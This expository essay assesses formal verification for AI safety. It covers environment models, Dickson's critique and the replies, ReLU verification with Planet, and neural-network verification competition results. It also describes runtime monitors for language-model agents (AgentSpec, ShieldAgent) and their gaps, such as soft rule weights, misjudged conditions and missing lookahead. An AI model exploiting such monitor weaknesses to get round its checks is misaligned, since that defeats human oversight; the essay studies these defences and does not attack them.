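Several remedies make a model more realistic, but each adds assumptions. Probabilistic shields, which Könighofer and colleagues review, use the probability of a danger instead of only whether it is possible, so a very unlikely danger no longer blocks an action. These probabilities have to be right. A drone shield computed for a 5% chance of a gust gives no assurance if the chance is really 10%.

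If sensors are imperfect, a shield can track every state that fits the readings so far and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. If the tank's gauge may be wrong by up to 2 litres, a reading of 92 could mean 94, so the shield has to block opening when the gauge reads above 91 instead of 93. The agent loses some freedom, and the guarantee now assumes that the gauge's error never exceeds 2 litres, so it would no longer hold if the gauge stuck.

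Dalrymple and colleagues propose learning the model where nobody can write it by hand. Besides the Bayesian approach, they suggest having language models write the world model as a program that people could read and audit. They name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges. Human behaviour is especially hard to capture, and they doubt that a model of it could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of actions people might take and requiring safety for all of them, much as Prebet and colleagues did with the other car. A wide set makes the guarantee more robust but leaves the system fewer permitted actions, while a narrow one may omit something that somebody eventually does.

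The most ambitious option is to derive the model from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physical laws would not be enough because, for example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

### Does every safety method need a model?

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection more generally. They write that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. Testing, for example, assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use. This is a good reason not to single out formal methods for having assumptions, but it does not show that the assumptions are accurate enough. Testing also has an advantage, because driving on a real road exposes a car to real conditions, including ones nobody has thought to describe.

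They add that a guarantee can account for doubt about the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for *n* steps if the model is right. The system is then safe with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error chance of 0.001 per step, this comes to about 37% over 1,000 steps, or less than 17 minutes at one step per second. The figure is a lower bound, since many model errors do no harm, but it is a weak guarantee. A 99% guarantee would require an error chance of about 1 in 100,000 per step over the same 1,000 steps, and about 1 in 3 billion over a year of one-second steps. Someone would also have to justify that number, presumably with data. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying systems for limited periods and verifying them again before each renewal, which keeps *n* small but does not reduce *e*.

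Their remaining argument is that an AI system capable enough to endanger humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because a planner needs only one route that works and can correct itself along the way, whereas a verifier has to cover every route the system might take. The planner's knowledge may also be in a form nobody can inspect.

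### Dickson's critique and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) makes the most sustained criticism of such proposals. His central claim is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only bugs in the code. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect code would not reduce the rest.

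He argues that the threats people worry about most are far too complex to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was roughly the limit at the time, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start a simulation of a human body is also missing. And if a DNA synthesizer came with a proof of safety, its buyer would still have to establish that the physical machine matched the one described in the proof, without defects or hidden changes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says of biology, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that such proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

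A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he attacks a stronger proposal than the one actually made, because ensuring that a synthesizer cannot make *certain* pathogens does not require simulating human bodies. The objection is partly right, since Dalrymple and colleagues do give that narrow example, and a check against a list of known sequences would achieve much of it. But elsewhere in the same paper they describe a system that rejects any sequence that could harm human health, and Dickson's criticism applies fully to that system.

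Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, also replied to Dickson. He argued that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He gave the example of bridges, which engineers build with well-founded confidence by following precise rules, and said a proof assistant could certify that a new design follows them. He added that a proof does not always require a simulation. For example, one can use the conservation of energy to bound the motion of a mass on a spring for all time without computing its path.

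These are good answers for bridges and springs, but the rules for bridges are trustworthy because of long experience with bridges, and there is no comparable record for advanced AI. Another commenter raised a similar objection about software. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its memory, but it is unclear how anyone could specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a description of everything the program might affect.

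In the same reply, Omohundro cited the theorem prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 as an example of rapid progress and reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. Dickson thought the difficulty lay in modelling and specification, which a better prover does not resolve.

Dickson and Omohundro are closer on what to build than their exchange suggests. Dickson expects formal verification to keep making cars and drones safer by checking their approximate models of the world, without proving that they will never crash. When asked whether he meant to prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure such as hardware and cryptography against AI attacks. People can write down most of what must not happen with components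 like these.

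## Whether the methods scale to large learned systems

Even when the specification and the environment model are right, there is no guarantee unless the check finishes. Verifying a network takes more computation as the network grows, while the computation needed for a shield grows with the environment model, regardless of the learner's size.

### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

Planet handles networks built largely from ReLU units. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *c*, then outputs *c* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Ehlers calls these two cases the unit's phases. Once every phase is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming (a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities) can find a bad input or show that none exists. But the phases depend on the input, so if *n* units could be in either phase, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations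 to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They combined ReLU units into gadgets that imitate logical operations, so that a network can encode a logical formula and an input that violates the property corresponds to a solution of the formula. Every known algorithm for solving such formulas takes exponential time on some of them. This result concerns the worst case, however, and tools may still be fast on many of the networks people train.

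### How Planet works

Planet replaces each unit with a few linear inequalities that allow slightly more than the unit can actually do, so that one linear program can rule out many combinations of phases at once. For example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 can compute the distance between them. One ReLU unit receives the first input minus the second, another receives the second minus the first, and the network adds their outputs to get *y*. If the bad case is that the inputs differ by at most 0.2 and yet *y* is at least 0.5, Planet can prove that it never happens.

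It begins with plain intervals. Each unit's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. *y* is therefore at most 2, which does not rule out the bad case.

Next comes the triangular relaxation. If a unit's input *c* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, its output *d* satisfies

*d* ≥ 0, *d* ≥ *c*, and *d* ≤ *u*(*c* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, the last inequality becomes *d* ≤ (*c* + 1)/2. On a graph of *d* against *c*, the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At *c* = 0 the real output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.5. The other unit's input is −*c*, so its output is at most (1 − *c*)/2. Adding the two limits gives *y* ≤ 1, which is better than 2 but still not enough.

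Planet then adds the description of the bad case to the linear program and computes new bounds for every unit. Because the inputs differ by at most 0.2, *c* now lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The new triangles limit the two outputs to at most (*c* + 0.2)/2 and (0.2 − *c*)/2, so *y* is at most 0.2. This contradicts *y* ≥ 0.5, which completes the proof before Planet has tried any phase.

Larger networks are rarely this easy, so Planet also searches. A SAT solver, a program that looks for solutions to logical formulas, fixes one unit's phase at a time, which makes the linear program exact for that unit. Fixing one phase can also determine another. In an example from the paper, a MaxPool unit outputs the larger of two values, one of which is at least 0.1. If the solver switches off the unit that supplies the other value, that value becomes 0, so the output must be the first value. Planet infers this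 without solving another linear program.

If the phases fixed so far leave the linear program without a solution, Planet looks for a small group of them that causes the conflict. For example, if three of a network's n ReLU units can't all be on together, Planet records this as a rule and skips all 2ⁿ⁻³ combinations in which they are. The search ends when the linear program has a solution for a full set of phases, which gives a bad input, or when the rules exclude every combination, which proves that no bad input exists.

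### What Planet could do in 2017

Ehlers tested his tool, Planet, on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory. A set of 500 problems came from a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. For 100 example situations, he searched for the largest change to the six inputs that could not alter the prediction. General-purpose solvers were too slow to be practical until he also gave them Planet's linear inequalities. The commercial solver Gurobi was then a bit faster than Planet in most cases, which suggests that the inequalities mattered more than Planet's custom search.

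The other network had 1,341 nodes and classified handwritten digits with 95% accuracy. Ehlers took one image of a 3 and checked whether noise could make the network classify it as a 4. Planet ruled this out in 1 minute 47 seconds for noise of up to 8% in each pixel, with the pixels near the border held fixed. At 12%, it had produced no answer after four hours. The 8% result does not rule out misclassification as any of the other eight digits.

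Ehlers also used Planet to search for pictures that the network scores as a 2 by a wide margin over every other digit. It found one with a margin of 30 in 33 minutes and proved in under 5 minutes that a margin of 50 is impossible, but after four hours it had not determined whether a margin of 35 is possible. Questions near the limit of what is possible seem to be the hardest. He had simplified the digit network beforehand, because solving a single linear program for the original took more than 30 minutes and Planet solves linear programs for every node. He described the tool as still "quite fragile and prone to timeouts" on difficult properties.

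Planet's program also offers a weaker guarantee than its algorithm. The program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and its only protection against rounding errors is a fixed margin of 0.0001 when it compares values. A larger error could in principle make it miss a bad input. Ehlers found no disagreement with Yices, a solver that uses exact arithmetic, but this test doesn't rule out such errors. Strictly speaking, Level 9 on the verifier scale of Dalrymple and colleagues therefore fits Planet's algorithm better than the program.

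### From Planet to the 2026 competition

Planet's triangle relaxation has stayed in use longer than the tool itself. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel and colleagues (2018) treated Planet and Reluplex as versions of branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards every case whose bounds exclude a violation. In later work they called the triangle the "Planet relaxation" and compared it with other ways of bounding a network.

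Researchers now compare their verification tools in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

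The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a variant of Planet's relaxation that takes less computation. The variant keeps the triangle's upper edge but replaces the two lower edges with one line of adjustable slope. This lets α,β-CROWN compute bounds layer by layer on a graphics processor, mostly without large linear programs. It found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

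Progress since 2017 is clearest on a set of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, which Katz and colleagues used. The original runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report these results for α,β-CROWN, among others:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
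|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advisories | 13,000 | Advisories obey set rules over ranges of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight noise in all pixels leaves the label unchanged | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Slight noise in all pixels leaves the label unchanged | 177 of 200 |
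| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels leave the label unchanged | 18 of 18 |

Size is not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner settled all of the VGG-16 problems. When the input can change only slightly, many units have only one possible phase. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products poorly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result needs caution. The set leaves out pictures with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a tool that reports proofs of false claims. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets.

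Verification also tends to need networks trained for it, and these can be less accurate. One such network in the competition classifies only 57% of ordinary test photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35% of the photos against noise of about 3% per pixel. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that leading tools also usually give up completeness to handle large networks, which means they may stop without an answer even when the network is safe.

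Most of these properties concern only a network's output, but one set of problems combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety certificate in a single network. The tools must show that every state the certificate admits is permitted and that the system never leaves those states, which is close to what a shield's winning region provides. The winner settled all 12 problems, but these networks have at most 4,000 parameters and the systems have two to six state variables.

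### How far this is from language models

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGG-16, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion. The gap also applies to the competition's sentence classifier, because a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that classifies the list.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. The check uses a bound that relies partly on an empirical estimate, doubled for safety, so the result is evidence but not strictly a proof.

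Even a strict proof of this kind would cover only the next token after texts very close to a given text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a guarantee for all prompts is much harder. The number of prompts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A proof is feasible only if the set of prompts has structure it can use, such as the set of all prompts that match a pattern.

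### Shields and large environments

A shield avoids this problem, but its own size depends on the environment. The game for one water tank had about 600 positions. A joint shield for three such tanks has to track every combination of levels and valve histories, or 600³ = 216 million positions. Ten tanks would require about 6 × 10²⁷.

If nothing connects the three tanks, engineers can build a separate shield of 600 positions for each. A rule that only one valve may be open at a time makes separate shields unworkable, because two tanks could run low at once and the shield has to plan for both. Since the time to solve a game grows in proportion to its size, the three-tank game would take about 360,000 times as long as the one-tank game. Symbolic methods, which describe large sets of positions with formulas instead of listing them, often reduce the work greatly, but they aren't guaranteed to.

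A language-model agent that browses the web or runs code is a much harder case because its surroundings include files, websites and people, and nobody has a finite model that covers all the ways these might behave.

### Rules for language-model agents

Researchers have therefore tried enforcing rules on such agents without solving a game. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the system prompts the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider. The checks take milliseconds, whatever the size of the model.

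In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Excluding two categories in which the code the agent ran lacked the flaw it had been told to write, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs it tried to run (91%). Most of the misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged 3 of 25. In a household simulation, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop, while the agent's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

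These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples instead, the rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards.

AgentSpec also lacks the lookahead that makes a shield's guarantee possible. It checks the next action against what has happened so far, but does not compute whether a safe action will still be available afterwards. With only this check, a rule against driving off a cliff would let a car accelerate until it was too late to brake. An engineer could add a rule about braking distance, but would have to work out that distance separately.

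*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) is closer to Ehlers's work in vocabulary. The system uses GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents and translate them into temporal logic. When the protected agent proposes an action, language models and other tools determine which conditions in the relevant rules are true, and a program checks the rules against those results. The system weights the rules by their learned importance to reach a final verdict, so breaking one does not always block an action. Chen and colleagues chose soft weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and strict enforcement would raise too many false alarms.

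On recorded agent behaviour, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules, with false alarms in 4.8% of cases. In live tests across six web environments, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy ranged from 50.7% to 80.5%, compared with 22.8% to 67.9% without protection, but in the worst environment about half the completed tasks still broke a rule. The logic check can be exact and still give the wrong verdict if a language model has misjudged one of the conditions. ShieldAgent is therefore a useful filter, but it lacks the kind of guarantee that Alshiekh and colleagues proved for their shields.

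### What cheaper proofs change

AI has made proofs easier to produce. Google DeepMind reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that its system AlphaProof had solved three of that year's six olympiad problems. AlphaProof wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI provers have since improved a great deal, so Omohundro's optimism about them was justified.

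AI can also build the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build one called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems in the main track without a recorded error. The competition does not require tools to supply a checkable proof when they report that a property holds, so mistakes are usually discovered only when a tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal. These proofs would let people use a verifier written by AI without trusting its code.

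Better provers still face a mathematical limit. Because finding a bad input is NP-complete, all safe networks would have short proofs of their safety only if two classes of problems, NP and co-NP, were the same. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are, and so would expect some safe networks to have no short proof for any prover to find. Training networks to be easy to verify may avoid such cases, with some loss of accuracy.

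AlphaProof also started from exact statements, because people had translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand. The problems required no model of the world. For an AI agent, someone would still have to supply both the specification and the environment model.

Proofs that are easy to produce may therefore help most where people do not try to verify the large network at all. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that people need not deploy powerful networks directly and could instead have them write programs that come with proofs. He reports success rates for AI-written verified code of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and expects them to rise soon. The proof covers the finished program, which can be far smaller and more orderly than the network that wrote it. This approach suits controllers, shields and other programs that people can specify.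 It helps less with an assistant that holds open-ended conversations, because people would still be using the network itself.
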